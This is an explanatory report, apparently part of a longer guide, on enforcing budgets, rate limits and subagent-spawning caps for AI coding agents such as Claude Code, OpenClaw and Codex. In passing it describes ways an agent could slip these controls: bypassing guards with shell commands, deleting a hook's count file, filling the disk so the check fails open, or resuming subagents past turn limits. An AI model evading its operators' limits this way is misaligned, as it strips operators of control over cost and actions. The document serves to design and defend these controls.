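Zhang and colleagues recommend deriving the limits from the policies of everyone responsible for the run rather than copying the values from their experiments.

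### Who sets which limit

The provider has the most reliable record of usage and can cap a whole account. The organization running the agents decides how much each application or workflow may spend. The developer of a workflow knows what counts as progress, such as which tests must pass before the agent may spend more. The user knows how much a particular task is worth and can set a lower limit for it.

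Under this arrangement, the agent program enforces every limit that applies, so the strictest one takes effect. If the provider account has $500 left, the organization allows $50 per run, the developer allows $20 for this workflow and the user chooses $10, the run may spend $10. If the user chooses $100 instead, the run may spend $20. If the account has only $3 left, the run may spend $3. Limits in different units, such as 200 calls and $10, can't be ranked this way, so the program enforces both and the run stops at whichever it reaches first.

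When a user's limit differs from the organization's, the tighter one should apply because each protects something different. The organization's limit protects money and services that other people need, so a user working on one task shouldn't be able to loosen it. If the looser limit applied, an attacker could also override the organization's limit by raising a number in a project file. A user who lowers a limit mainly risks interrupting their own task.

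Under this rule, an old or careless limit at any level can stop legitimate work, even if everyone else has chosen sensible values. The agent program should therefore report which limit stopped the run and who can change it. The user can then ask that person for an increase, but neither the user nor the agent should be able to grant it alone.

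## How are limits kept when agents start other agents?

Once an agent can start other agents, a limit on each agent no longer limits the whole run. If every agent has its own $10 budget, an agent and its five subagents can spend $60 between them without breaking any limit. If the subagents can also start agents, the total depends on how many agents there are across all levels.

### How spawning multiplies

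Suppose every agent starts b subagents, and the tree has d levels below the main agent. The total number of subagents is:

b + b² + … + b^d

The table shows the result when every agent starts five others and each subagent makes ten model calls. Ten calls cost about $0.17 at the cached input prices used earlier.

| Level | New subagents | Total so far | Total input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | $1 |
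| 2 | 25 | 30 | $5 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 | $27 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 | $134 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 | $673 |

With a separate $10 budget for each agent, the 3,905 subagents could spend $39,050.

Four-fifths of the subagents are on the bottom level, so removing that level cuts the total from 3,905 to 780. Allowing four children per agent instead of five only cuts it to 1,364. Real trees are rarely this regular, because the model sets the number of subagents for each task, but limits still have to hold in the worst case.

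### What each kind of limit does

A depth limit stops an endless chain in which each agent starts just one more. It doesn't limit how many subagents each agent can start, so with a depth limit of one, the main agent could still start 1,000.

A limit on children per agent caps the width of the tree, but its effect depends on whether it counts all children or only active ones. With a lifetime limit of five children per agent, a tree with five levels of subagents can have at most 3,905 of them. A limit of five active children lets an agent start another whenever one finishes, so if each child takes two minutes, one agent could start 150 an hour for as long as it runs.

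A concurrency limit slows spawning less when subagents finish quickly, so it is weakest against a loop of quick failures. If N agents can run at once and each takes t minutes, the run can start 60N/t agents an hour. With 20 slots and five-minute tasks, that is 240 an hour. If a fault makes every subagent fail after six seconds and the parent keeps replacing them, the run can start 12,000 an hour.

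Only a cap on the total ever started puts a ceiling on the number of agents over time. In outline, a program that enforces all four limits does this:

```
before starting a subagent:
    refuse if the parent is already at the lowest level allowed
    refuse if the parent has too many active children
    refuse if too many subagents are running in the whole session
    refuse if the session has started too many subagents in total
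    otherwise: add 1 to the three counts and start the subagent one level down
when a subagent finishes:
    subtract 1 from the parent's active children and from the running count
```

Because the total never goes down, the limit works, but it can also stop a long, legitimate session. A budget shared by the whole tree has a similar effect without counting agents. A $10 budget pays for about 58 ten-call subagents at $0.17 each, however the tree is arranged.

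### Runaway chains in Claude Code

On June 10, 2026, Claude Code began letting subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. According to Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026), the cap was meant to prevent runaway trees of agents working at the same time.

However, the cap at first applied only to background subagents, which run while their parent keeps working. Foreground subagents, whose parent waits for them to finish, could start nested chains with no limit until Anthropic fixed the bug and applied the same five-level cap to them. *Changelog*, an unofficial copy of the release notes, dates the fix to June 17.

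A user had apparently reported the problem on GitHub two days earlier, as issue 68619. The details come from *The Slot Machine That Codes* (2026), a critical blog post by NineTwoThree, which sells AI development services. According to the post, the user described subagents fifty levels deep that ignored a setting meant to disable forking. In one session, the subagents used 4 million tokens in under five minutes and exhausted the user's five-hour allowance. Anthropic's release note confirms the unlimited chains but gives no figures for their depth or token use.

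The token figure is plausible because a small tree of agents could reach it. A ten-call subagent in the earlier example reads 190,000 tokens, so 21 of them would read about 4 million. A limit on children per agent wouldn't prevent this, because the 21 subagents could form a chain in which each agent has only one child.

NineTwoThree also reports that the issue was still open on July 7. That may mean only that nobody had closed it, but the first fix did leave gaps. On June 23, Anthropic corrected two errors in how the program tracked depth. Subagents hadn't kept their original depth when they resumed, and forks, which start with a copy of the parent's conversation, hadn't counted toward the cap. If a subagent on level five resumed as if it were on level one, it could start another four levels. To enforce a depth limit, the program must therefore track each agent's level accurately, however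 the agent starts or restarts.

### How Claude Code's limits changed

Over the next few weeks, Anthropic added two more limits, changed the depth twice and removed one of the new limits.

| Date in 2026 | Levels of subagents | Running at once | Total per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | 5 | No limit | No limit |
| July 17 | 5 | No limit | 200 |
| July 21 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| July 24 | 3 | 20 | 200 |
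| August 7 | 3 | 20 | No limit |

These are the defaults, and the last row still applied in early November. The changelog describes the cap of 200 as a way to stop runaway delegation loops and the limit of 20 as a way to keep a single message from starting an unlimited number of background agents, but it gives no measurements to support either number. Operators who depend on a particular depth or concurrency limit should set it explicitly, because the default depth changed from five to one to three in about six weeks.

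The spending cap also failed to stop background subagents until a fix in the July 21 release, according to *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). A user could set a budget for a run and still pay for subagents that kept running after it was spent. The current version stops them, but the bug is a good reason to test a budget with subagents running before relying on it.

Of these limits, only the total cap would have ended a steady loop of short-lived subagents. With 20 slots and one-minute tasks, the old cap would have stopped the loop after ten minutes. Without it, the loop could start 28,800 subagents in a day. An operator can replace the cap with a budget or with a hook that counts requests to start a subagent.

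According to Anthropic, the limit of 20 blocks only subagents that the model starts with the Agent tool. A fork that the user starts takes up a slot, but the limit never blocks it. Resuming a finished subagent also takes a slot without checking the limit, so the number running can rise above 20. Sessions with an effort setting called ultracode are exempt.

Workflows, which can coordinate hundreds of agents on a large job, have separate limits. Since July 24, Claude Code's default guideline has been to aim for fewer than 15 agents per workflow, but Anthropic describes this as advisory.

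An agent may also be able to get around the limits with a shell command, much as it can use `sed -i` to change files without the edit tool. In February, Anthropic added a guard against launching Claude Code inside another Claude Code session. But a changelog entry from November describes non-interactive runs inside a session, so the guard may not cover every case.

### What happens at the limit

At the depth limit, Claude Code withholds the Agent tool from the subagent. The subagent then can't request another agent, so it does the work itself and returns one summary. This is better than refusing each request, because a subagent's depth doesn't change while it works, so every attempt would be refused and waste tokens.

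Forks are an exception. A fork at the limit still has the tool in its list, but calling it returns an error. This is presumably because a fork receives the same tools as its parent, which helps it reuse the parent's cached context.

Claude Code treats the concurrency limit differently, keeping the tool available because a slot may open at any moment. If 20 subagents are already running, an attempt to start another returns an error message with an instruction not to retry.

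An operator can also withhold the tool for starting agents from one kind of subagent at any level. For example, a code reviewer that only needs to read files has little reason to start other agents.

### OpenClaw and Codex

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant in the skill attack described earlier, has looser defaults. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, as of October 2026 subagents could nest five levels deep, and each agent could have five active children. A separate setting let each agent have eight child runs in progress at once, but the limit of five active children would normally take effect first.

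Both of OpenClaw's limits on children apply to each agent separately. Its defaults of five children per agent and five levels allow 3,905 subagents to be active at once. Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session. At OpenClaw's highest settings, 20 children and five levels, the number is almost 3.4 million, though the computer or the provider's rate limits would stop the tree long before it reached that size.

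| | Claude Code, November 2026 | OpenClaw, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of subagents | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Limit on agents at once | 20 per session | 5 active children per agent | 6 open agents |
| Most subagents active at once | 20, with some exceptions | 3,905 | 6 |

One of OpenClaw's sample configurations lowers the depth limit to two, which reduces the maximum number of subagents from 3,905 to 30. It also stops each subagent after 15 minutes, so none can occupy a slot forever, but the parent can then fill the slot again.

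OpenClaw also withholds the spawning tools from agents at the lowest level. It applies the current depth setting to existing sessions, so an operator who notices a growing tree can lower the setting to take those tools away from agents that are already running. Cancelling an agent also cancels everything below it in the tree, so its subagents don't keep incurring costs when nobody is waiting for their results.

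Codex allows a much smaller tree, with one level of subagents and six open agents by default. Vaughan's *Token Budget Overruns* describes an additional token budget, still under development, that covers a session and its subagents together. It arrived in version 0.142.0 on June 23, 2026. The operator sets a total and can weight input and output tokens differently.

Sharing the budget prevents three subagents from each using the full amount, but the total has to be large enough for the whole tree of agents. Vaughan's main example allows 100,000 tokens and counts input in full. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median model call reread about 119,000 tokens, so a single typical call late in a coding session would use up the budget.

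### How two agents spend the same money

Agents can overspend a shared budget even when every agent checks it. Suppose $1.00 is left and two subagents each want to make a call that costs $0.60.

| Step | What happens | Recorded balance | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the balance and finds $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | Agent B reads the balance and finds $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
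| 3 | A makes its call, since $0.60 is less than $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 4 | B makes its call for the same reason | $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| 5 | A subtracts $0.60 from the $1.00 it read and saves the result | $0.40 | −$0.20 |
| 6 | B does the same | $0.40 | −$0.20 |

This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations run. The agents have overspent by $0.20, but the record still shows $0.40 left, so a third agent could make another call. The overspending grows with the number of agents. If 20 subagents read the $1.00 balance at the same time, they could spend $12.

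Khan tested this race with agents that shared a budget under asyncio, a standard Python system for switching between tasks while they wait. The version without a lock overshot its budget in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the budget correctly, including a Python counter with a lock, never overshot in 30 runs each.

The experiment was designed to expose the race, so the 30 failures don't show how often it happens in practice. The 30 clean runs with the lock are too few to rule out a rare failure, since by the earlier 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The lock makes checking and changing the balance a single step, which is a better reason to trust it than the clean runs.

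Vaughan concludes instead that ordinary counters are unsuitable when several agents share a budget, and argues that Codex avoids the race because it does its accounting in a single thread. Neither point follows from Khan's results. The counter with a lock worked, and asyncio normally runs in a single thread too. A single-threaded program can still switch to agent B after agent A has checked the balance but before it has subtracted the cost. Codex may well avoid this, but using a single thread doesn't guarantee it.

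### One counter with a lock

The simplest remedy is to make the check and the subtraction a single step that no other agent can interrupt:

```
before each model call:
    take the lock
    if the balance covers the estimated cost: subtract it and allow the call
    otherwise: refuse the call
    release the lock
```

The program subtracts an estimate, known as a reservation, because the actual amount isn't available until the call ends. It should also release the lock before the call starts. If it held the lock during 30-second calls, 20 agents would have to make their calls one at a time, and a round of calls would take ten minutes instead of 30 seconds.

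With one counter, any agent can use whatever money is left, which suits work whose cost is hard to predict. But one subagent in a loop can spend the money that all the others need. The lock also protects only code that uses it, so a single model call made without it can cause the race condition again. If the agents run on several machines, the counter has to be in a service they all share, such as a database.

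Agent counts need the same protection. If the limit is 20 and 19 subagents are running, two parents that check at the same moment may both find a free slot and start a subagent, so that 21 run. A hook that counts spawns can have this fault if it reads a number from a file, adds one and writes it back, because several agents may trigger the hook at once.

### Splitting the budget

A parent can also divide its budget among its children. If it has $10, it might keep $1 and give each of five children $1.80. The children then don't share a balance, so they can't race each other, and a child stuck in a loop can spend only its own share.

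If a budget is split equally among child agents, one can run out while others have money left. Suppose five children get $1.80 each, but one needs $3 and the other four need $0.50 each. The job costs only $5, but the first child stops at $1.80 while the others have $5.20 left over. Children can return what they don't use, but this may come too late for one that has already stopped.

Splitting the budget also limits depth in practice. If every agent divides its whole budget equally among five subagents, $10 becomes $2 per agent on the first level, $0.40 on the second and $0.08 on the third. A subagent that makes ten calls costs about $0.17, so agents on the third level couldn't finish ten calls.

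In Khan's delegation tests, no child agent exceeded its share in 180 cases, and total spending stayed within the cap in all 60 runs. But the parent has to subtract each share from its own balance. If it gives a child $1.80 without subtracting it, both agents can spend the same $1.80, which is a new version of the double-spending problem.

### Making double spending a compile error

Khan's own remedy for that mistake is a library for Rust, a programming language that tracks which part of a program owns each value. In this library, a budget is a value that the program can't copy. When a parent gives its budget to a child, the parent loses it, and any later line in which the parent tries to spend it causes a compile error. Splitting a budget likewise replaces the original with its parts.

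The benefit is that developers don't have to remember the rule. For a single agent, Khan found no advantage over a four-line Python counter, since neither overshot in 30 runs. With several agents, a correctly locked counter also works, but a developer who forgets the lock gets no warning until the bill arrives.

The compiler checks who holds the budget but not what a call will cost, so the cap still depends on arithmetic at run time and a high enough estimate of each call's cost. The library also uses a lock in an extension that lets several customers share one pool of money.

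None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, so to use the library, most teams would have to rewrite the part of their system that delegates work. Khan connected the library to one Rust agent framework, and the session cap held with several subagents running at once, but one integration is little evidence about others. For most existing agents, a counter with a lock is more practical, ideally with a maximum for each child so that a single loop can't use up the shared budget.

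## What changes when the check runs before the call and not after it?

A check that runs before a call can block it, while one that runs afterwards can at best block the next call. Checking afterwards is good enough if the call cost a few cents, but not if it deleted a database. But a check that runs first has to rely on an estimate of what the call will cost or change.

### One call through a pre-tool hook

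Suppose an agent in Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code first runs any script the developer has registered for the `PreToolUse` event. The script receives the tool's name (`Bash`, for shell commands) and its arguments, here the command text. The call waits until the script finishes.

This Python script, for macOS or Linux, refuses a tool's 31st call within 60 seconds:

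```python
import fcntl, json, sys, time

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
with open("/var/tmp/calls-" + call["tool_name"], "a+") as f:
    fcntl.flock(f, fcntl.LOCK_EX)
    f.seek(0)
    now = time.time()
    recent = [t for t in map(float, f) if now - t < 60]
    if len(recent) >= 30:
        print("Limit of 30 calls a minute reached", file=sys.stderr)
        sys.exit(2)
    f.seek(0)
    f.truncate()
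    f.writelines(f"{t}\n" for t in recent + [now])
```

The script applies the sliding window described earlier and keeps the times of the tool's recent calls in a file. If the tool has reached its limit, the script prints a message and exits with code 2. Otherwise it adds the current time to the file and exits with code 0. The lock prevents a race condition when the agent requests several calls at once.

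If the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and the model receives the script's printed message as the tool's error. If it exits with code 0, the call still has to pass Claude Code's normal permission rules, where the user may refuse it, so the script counts attempts rather than completed commands.

Each tool has its own count file, so the limit applies per tool. If the developer also registers the script for the Agent, Write and Edit tools, it limits subagent starts and file edits too. Hooks in settings files also run on subagents' tool calls, so all the agents on the machine share these counts. The script also receives each subagent's ID, which the developer could add to the file name to count each subagent separately.

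The count covers only calls that reach the hook. When a user mentions a file with an @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts the contents without a tool call, so a limit on reads doesn't count it. On Windows, many shell commands go through a separate PowerShell tool, so a hook registered only for Bash doesn't count those. An agent with shell access could reset the count by deleting the file that stores the times, so that file should be somewhere the agent's commands can't write.

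Users can turn off their own hooks with one setting, but only an administrator can turn off hooks in an organization's managed settings. A limit that protects other people's money or services should therefore go in the managed settings.

### What a later check can still stop

A PostToolUse hook runs after a tool call has succeeded. If it exits with code 2, the model gets the hook's message, but the command has already run. The hook can still end the whole run by returning an instruction to stop. A PostToolBatch hook runs after a group of parallel calls and before the next model call, and it can also end the loop. But if the model requests ten deletions at once, all ten happen before that hook runs.

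A hook that runs after the call has better information about shell commands such as `sed -i`, which change files without the edit tool. In some configurations, Claude Code gives the PostToolUse hook a list of up to 200 files that a command changed in a Git repository. But Anthropic warns that the list can omit changes or include changes made by another program, and recommends using it to find what to review, not to enforce a policy.

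A log monitor reads records of past calls and then alerts someone or stops the agent from outside. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists both blocking and logging as uses of hooks. If a developer sets a pre-tool hook to run in the background, Claude Code no longer waits for its result, so the hook still records each call but can't block it.

### Which spending controls stop requests

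Providers offer both spending alerts and spending limits, and the names can be misleading. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that a spend alert sends a notification while requests continue, whereas a hard spend limit makes requests fail with an error once recorded spending reaches the monthly amount. Enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can go slightly over the limit.

| Control | What it does | Does it stop calls? |
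|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's PreToolUse hook | Can refuse a tool call before it runs | Yes |
| Claude Code's PostToolUse hook | Responds after a tool call has run | Only later ones, by ending the run |
| Claude API rate limit | Returns an error and a waiting time | Yes, temporarily |
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | No |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Returns an error once recorded spending reaches the limit | Yes, after a possible delay |

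OpenAI's controls seem to have changed more than once. According to the settings page Willison (2024) quoted in May 2024, the API would reject requests beyond a project's monthly cap. An undated forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes different wording, under which requests continue after the budget runs out. In *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits had become notifications only.

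Users in a third thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, disagree about whether hard caps had been working, and one describes spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap. OpenAI's current guide is better evidence of how its controls work now than these individual reports. The reports are still a good reason to test a limit before relying on it, for example by setting it to $1 on a spare project and checking that requests fail.

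Khan says Anthropic's workspace spending limits play the same role as OpenAI's organization limits. Khan considers these provider limits stronger than any limit in the agent program, because no bug in that program can bypass them. However, they can't give each agent in a session its own budget or cover spending across several providers. Khan therefore recommends setting a limit for each agent within an overall provider limit.

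A runaway agent that uses up a monthly limit can also cut off every other program that shares that limit. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that a project limit covers only that project's traffic, so putting coding agents in a separate project would confine the outage to them.

### How far spending can overshoot

Let L be the budget, S the spending recorded so far and c the cost of the next call. A check before the call uses an estimate, e, and allows the call only if:

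S + e ≤ L

If the estimate e is never lower than the real cost, total spending after the call is at most S + e, which is within the budget, so there is no overshoot. When several agents share the budget, S must also include the money set aside for calls still in progress, or the race described in the previous section returns.

A program that checks only after each call will start another call whenever the amount spent, S, is below the limit, L. If S is one cent below L, the overshoot is almost the full cost of the call, c. If k calls are in progress when spending crosses the limit, the overshoot can be almost k times c.

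With an alert, calls continue until someone reacts. If the agent makes r calls a minute at an average cost of c, and the reaction takes t minutes, the overshoot is:

r · c · t

The table uses the speed and cost of the accounting agent in Mandiant's case study, about 250 calls a minute at $3.33 each.

| Control | Overshoot |
|---|---|
| Check before each call, with a high enough estimate | $0 |
| Check after each call, one call in progress | Up to $3.33 |
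| Check after each call, 20 calls in progress | Up to $67 |
| Provider's hard limit, if it took one minute to act | About $830 |
| Alert with a ten-minute reaction | About $8,300 |

The one-minute delay is hypothetical, because OpenAI doesn't say how long enforcement takes. For any given delay, a faster agent overshoots by more.

Checking after each call is good enough for the many budgets that are much larger than the cost of the most expensive call. An overshoot of $3.33 hardly matters on a $500 budget. But Khan's catalogue includes a model call of up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $8 at $4 per million. If an agent made that call at the end of a $1 budget, it would spend almost nine times its limit before the check ran.

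An alert can also work well if the agent spends slowly. At $4 an hour, roughly the rate of Albergotti's runaway, a ten-minute reaction costs 67 cents. An operator could allow for the reaction time by setting the alert below the real limit. The alert would have to go off at about $1,700 to keep the accounting agent under $10,000. But nobody knows in advance how fast a runaway will spend.

### Khan's comparison of mechanisms

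Khan compared five existing mechanisms with the Rust library described in the previous section, which refuses a model call whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget. The workload was based on a real failure in LangGraph, in which an agent keeps retrying after an error. Each mechanism ran 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. All five exceeded the cap in every run, while the library never did.

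Three of the five limit steps or turns and don't measure spending. The other two track spending but check it after each call. One is a function that Khan wrote to run inside LangGraph, and the other is LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards a program's requests to model providers.

In a second test, Khan used three other models and a cap of $0.0054, with ten runs for each combination. The last three columns show average spending as a percentage of that cap.

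| Mechanism | Runs over $0.02 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 30 of 30 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 30 of 30 | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 30 of 30 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, cost check after each call | 30 of 30 | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, cost check after each call | 30 of 30 | 105% | 168% | 113% |
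| Khan's library, check before each call | 0 of 30 | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The second test is more informative than the first because it shows how far spending went over the cap. AutoGen's limit of four turns kept spending to 32% of the cap with one model but let it reach 908% with another. A turn limit is therefore a poor substitute for a budget, even if it works with the model a team uses today. The two checks that ran after each call overshot the cap by at most 68%. That percentage is large only because a single call used so much of the half-cent budget.

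CrewAI's missing result shows another weakness of counting iterations. The Llama model produced malformed tool requests, and the framework ran out of retries before the agent reached its fifth iteration, so the limit never took effect. A budget that counted every attempt could have taken effect earlier.

The scores of 30 out of 30 are weaker evidence than they look because Khan set the models to vary their output as little as possible, which made the runs of each mechanism nearly identical. Khan says the cautious reading is to count them as one observation per mechanism. He relies more on 160 runs across four levels of randomness, in which the library never exceeded a cap and never refused a call it should have allowed.

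In the last row of the table, which covers Claude Haiku 4.5, the library stayed within the cap by refusing the first call, so the agent did no work. In separate runs with no budget, the same model stopped on its own after spending about 66% of the cap, so the library may have blocked work that would have fit within it. This is less likely with a realistic budget, which is much larger than the estimate for one call.

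The advantage comes from refusing calls early with a good estimate, not from using Rust. The four-line Python counter mentioned earlier did as well for a single agent with the same estimates. Agent Contracts, another framework that refuses calls in advance, also did as well as the library when Khan tested both with a $0.02 cap. But a Python imitation of the library with a cruder estimate spent 168% of the smaller cap on Claude Haiku 4.5, the same as the two checks that ran after each call.

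### The price of estimating first

Because a reservation has to be an estimate, Khan's library sets it close to the worst case. In outline, the amount is:

m · b · p + o · q

Here b is the size of the request in bytes, p is the price per input token, o is the maximum number of output tokens the program allows, and q is the price per output token. A token usually covers several bytes, so counting every byte as a token normally overestimates the input. The safety margin, m, covers any text the provider adds, such as instructions for using tools, and is 2 by default for Anthropic's models. After the call, the program replaces the reservation with the reported cost.

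Khan gives the typical reservation as four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates must have raised the average. More accurate methods are available.

| Method | Reserved amount compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the request in bytes | 4 to 6 times (median 2.5) | Almost none |
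| Size in bytes, adjusted using earlier calls | 2.1 times (median) | Almost none |
| Asking for an exact token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

A reservation five times too high can stop work early, though it doesn't raise the bill. If a call costs $0.10 and the program reserves $0.50, an agent with $0.45 left has to stop, although it could afford four more calls. In a trial with Rig, a Rust agent framework, the library completed 22 of 40 small tasks under a $0.05 cap and refused the other 18. It had spent $0.0404, and at the average cost per completed task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

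Parallel agents make this worse because they all hold reservations at the same time. If twenty subagents each reserve $0.50 for a call that costs $0.10, they need $10 available to spend $2. With less than that, some have to wait or stop. Counting tokens exactly avoids most of this problem, but adds 90 to 170 seconds to a run with 100 model calls. The delay matters more in a five-minute job than in an hour-long one.

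Prompt caching makes it harder to reserve the right amount before a call in a long coding run. In the earlier example, a call that reads 208,000 tokens costs about 5 cents if the cache is intact and $1.04 if it has expired. To guarantee that spending stays within the budget, the program has to assume that the cache has expired, so it reserves about 20 times the likely cost even if it counts the tokens perfectly. Reserving the likely cost instead is reasonable for most work, as long as the operator can accept that a call will occasionally go over by about a dollar.

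Reasoning models make the cost of a call even harder to estimate because they produce hidden text before the visible answer, and providers bill for it. Khan puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible output and warns that a limit on output tokens may not include it, in which case the estimate is no longer guaranteed to cover the call. Khan advises setting the provider's own limit on reasoning first, then reserving enough money to cover it. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens would add at most about 1.5 cents to a call. If the provider's output limit already includes reasoning, the ordinary estimate still works.

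### When the check itself fails

A pre-tool hook is a program that can crash, hang or go missing. When that happens, Anthropic's Claude Code lets the call through by default, which engineers call failing open. Exit code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but in Claude Code only exit code 2 reliably blocks a call. A mistyped path to the script therefore disables the limit, and the only sign is an error notice that may go unread overnight.

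The example script above can fail in this way. If its file of times contains anything except numbers, Python exits with code 1 and Claude Code runs the command. The damaged file stays in place, so every later call gets through as well. A full disk can also prevent the script from saving the new count, so an agent that fills the disk may disable its own limit.

If a hook hangs, Claude Code by default waits 600 seconds, then cancels the hook and lets the call continue. A hook can also send the details of each call to a web service and wait for an answer, but if the service is down, the calls go through. This is especially risky if the runaway agent itself overloaded the service.

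Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to choose the opposite, failing closed. This configuration runs the example script before every shell command, waits at most five seconds and blocks the command if the script fails:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["/opt/limits/count_calls.py"],
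        "timeout": 5,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

Anthropic suggests testing the setting without the script in place by asking Claude Code to run a harmless command such as `ls`, which it should refuse. The setting doesn't affect hooks that run in the background. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, hooks are functions in the developer's own program, and if one times out before a tool call, the call is blocked by default.

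If the program fails closed, any fault in the hook blocks calls that should have gone through. One typo in the script could block all shell commands, including those the agent needs to fix it. The choice between failing closed and failing open depends on whether wrongly blocking a call or wrongly allowing it does more harm. The program should fail closed for sending emails, changing a production system or starting subagents, because losing a few hours is better than an unlimited run. A limit on file reads can usually fail open, especially if a total budget still applies.

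The same choice applies to a budget when the provider doesn't report what a call cost. For example, if the program cancels a response halfway through, the final token count may never arrive. Treating the cost as zero would fail open. Counting the whole reservation as spent is safer, though it may end the run a little early.

### What later monitoring does better

A pre-call check works only if someone has already thought of the right rule. A user found the writes to Codex's diagnostic log by looking at disk activity, and no pre-tool hook could have counted them. Monitoring can reveal unusual activity before anyone understands the failure well enough to write a rule against it.

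Slow patterns are also easier to find afterwards. An agent that spends $4 an hour may look normal in each call and each hour, but its spending stands out in a daily total or in the weekly total of $672. Comparing runs can also reveal gradual changes, such as a nightly job that needs a few more calls every week because its instructions keep growing.

Monitoring can also correct the pre-call check. Khan points to four bug reports in which a provider's usage figures were missing or wrong, and simulated the effect of such errors on a budget. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When it reported a fifth of the true cost, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23%. An operator can do this only if the provider releases billing data quickly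 enough, but even a daily comparison would show that the estimates are wrong.

An alert can have a much lower threshold than a limit because a false alarm doesn't interrupt work. A team with a hard limit of $20 per run might set an alert at $8 and read the log of each run that triggers it. If most of those runs are legitimate, the team has evidence that the limit should stay well above $8. If several are loops, it can write a pre-tool check for that pattern. People will start to ignore the alerts if there are too many, so the team also needs to adjust the alert threshold.

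## What should happen once a limit is reached?

When a limit takes effect, the agent is usually partway through a task. The operator has five main ways to respond.

| Response | What it preserves | What it leaves half done | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call and tell the model why | The run and its context | The refused step | The model can finish another way |
| Make the call wait | The run and its context | Nothing, once the call goes ahead | The agent is working well but too fast |
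| Pause for a person | The files, the context and the remaining budget | The whole task, until someone answers | The next step is costly or hard to undo, and someone is available |
| End the run | The remaining budget | Any edits in progress | The agent is in a loop, or nobody is watching |
| Cut off the account | The account's remaining money | Work in every program that uses the account | An attack, a stolen key or an agent that has escaped its other limits |

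Waiting is the least disruptive response. If a token bucket gains a permit every two seconds, the agent program can hold a call for two seconds instead of returning an error, which avoids the extra model call needed to retry. But waiting only slows down an agent that is stuck in a loop.

Cutting off the whole account is the most disruptive response to a limit. If a rate limit or server error interrupts a foreground subagent that has already written some text, Claude Code returns the text with a note that the task is unfinished, according to Anthropic. If the subagent has only made tool calls, its parent gets an error and has to inspect the project to find out what changed. When the provider blocks the account, the parent can't make model calls either, so any cleanup has to happen without a model.

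### Refusing a call

Strands Agents' *Lesson 5*, a tutorial for a toolkit for building agents, limits each tool to three calls. In outline, its hook does this:

```
when a new request arrives:
    set every tool's count to 0
before each tool call:
    add 1 to that tool's count
    if the count is above 3: cancel the call and tell the model
        that the tool has reached its limit and not to call it again
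```

A message that the limit has been reached lets the model finish with the results it already has. If the limit is three calls and the model requests a fourth weather forecast, it can still answer using the first three.

The counts restart with each request, which makes sense in a chat, where a new question may need new calls. Restarting them is risky if another program sends the requests, because each retry can use the full limit again, as with the evaluating program described earlier.

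The hook blocks every further call to the tool but doesn't end the run. Each attempt still requires a model call, which costs about 5 cents at call 100 in the earlier cost example. At that price, retrying a blocked tool every ten seconds would cost about $18 an hour, even though the tool never runs.

A simple solution is to limit the number of refusals too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode returns the decision to the user after the second model blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session. A rate limiter could do the same, or end the run if nobody is available.

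### How models respond to a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks, using a checker to block calls that broke a policy. When the checker named the broken rule and gave a hint, instead of giving no reason, the models' attempts per blocked action fell from about 1.6 to about 1.4, and the share of blocked actions they later carried out correctly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

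Explaining a refusal helps, but only modestly. A model can satisfy some policy rules, for example by asking a customer to confirm, but it can't do anything about a used-up allowance. The refusal message should tell it what it can still do, such as save its work and report what remains.

Other tests show that the response depends heavily on the model and the situation, so a limit has to hold even if the model ignores the message. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), three models mostly stopped guessing when a search tool refused to return results for unanswerable questions, while three others, including Claude Opus 5.5, mostly still gave an answer. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), by contrast, Claude Code agents obeyed a server's notice to stay out even when their instructions said the owner had authorized the work.

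### Why a turn limit may not be final

A developer can limit a Claude Code subagent to, say, 20 turns. When the subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial and returns it to the parent agent. The parent can then resume the subagent with its full history.

Resuming a subagent that has reached its turn limit is useful if it was one test away from finishing, but it also lets a parent agent stuck in a loop keep a runaway subagent going. Resuming starts a new run, so if each run gets the full 20 turns, five resumes would allow 120 turns in total, including the original run.

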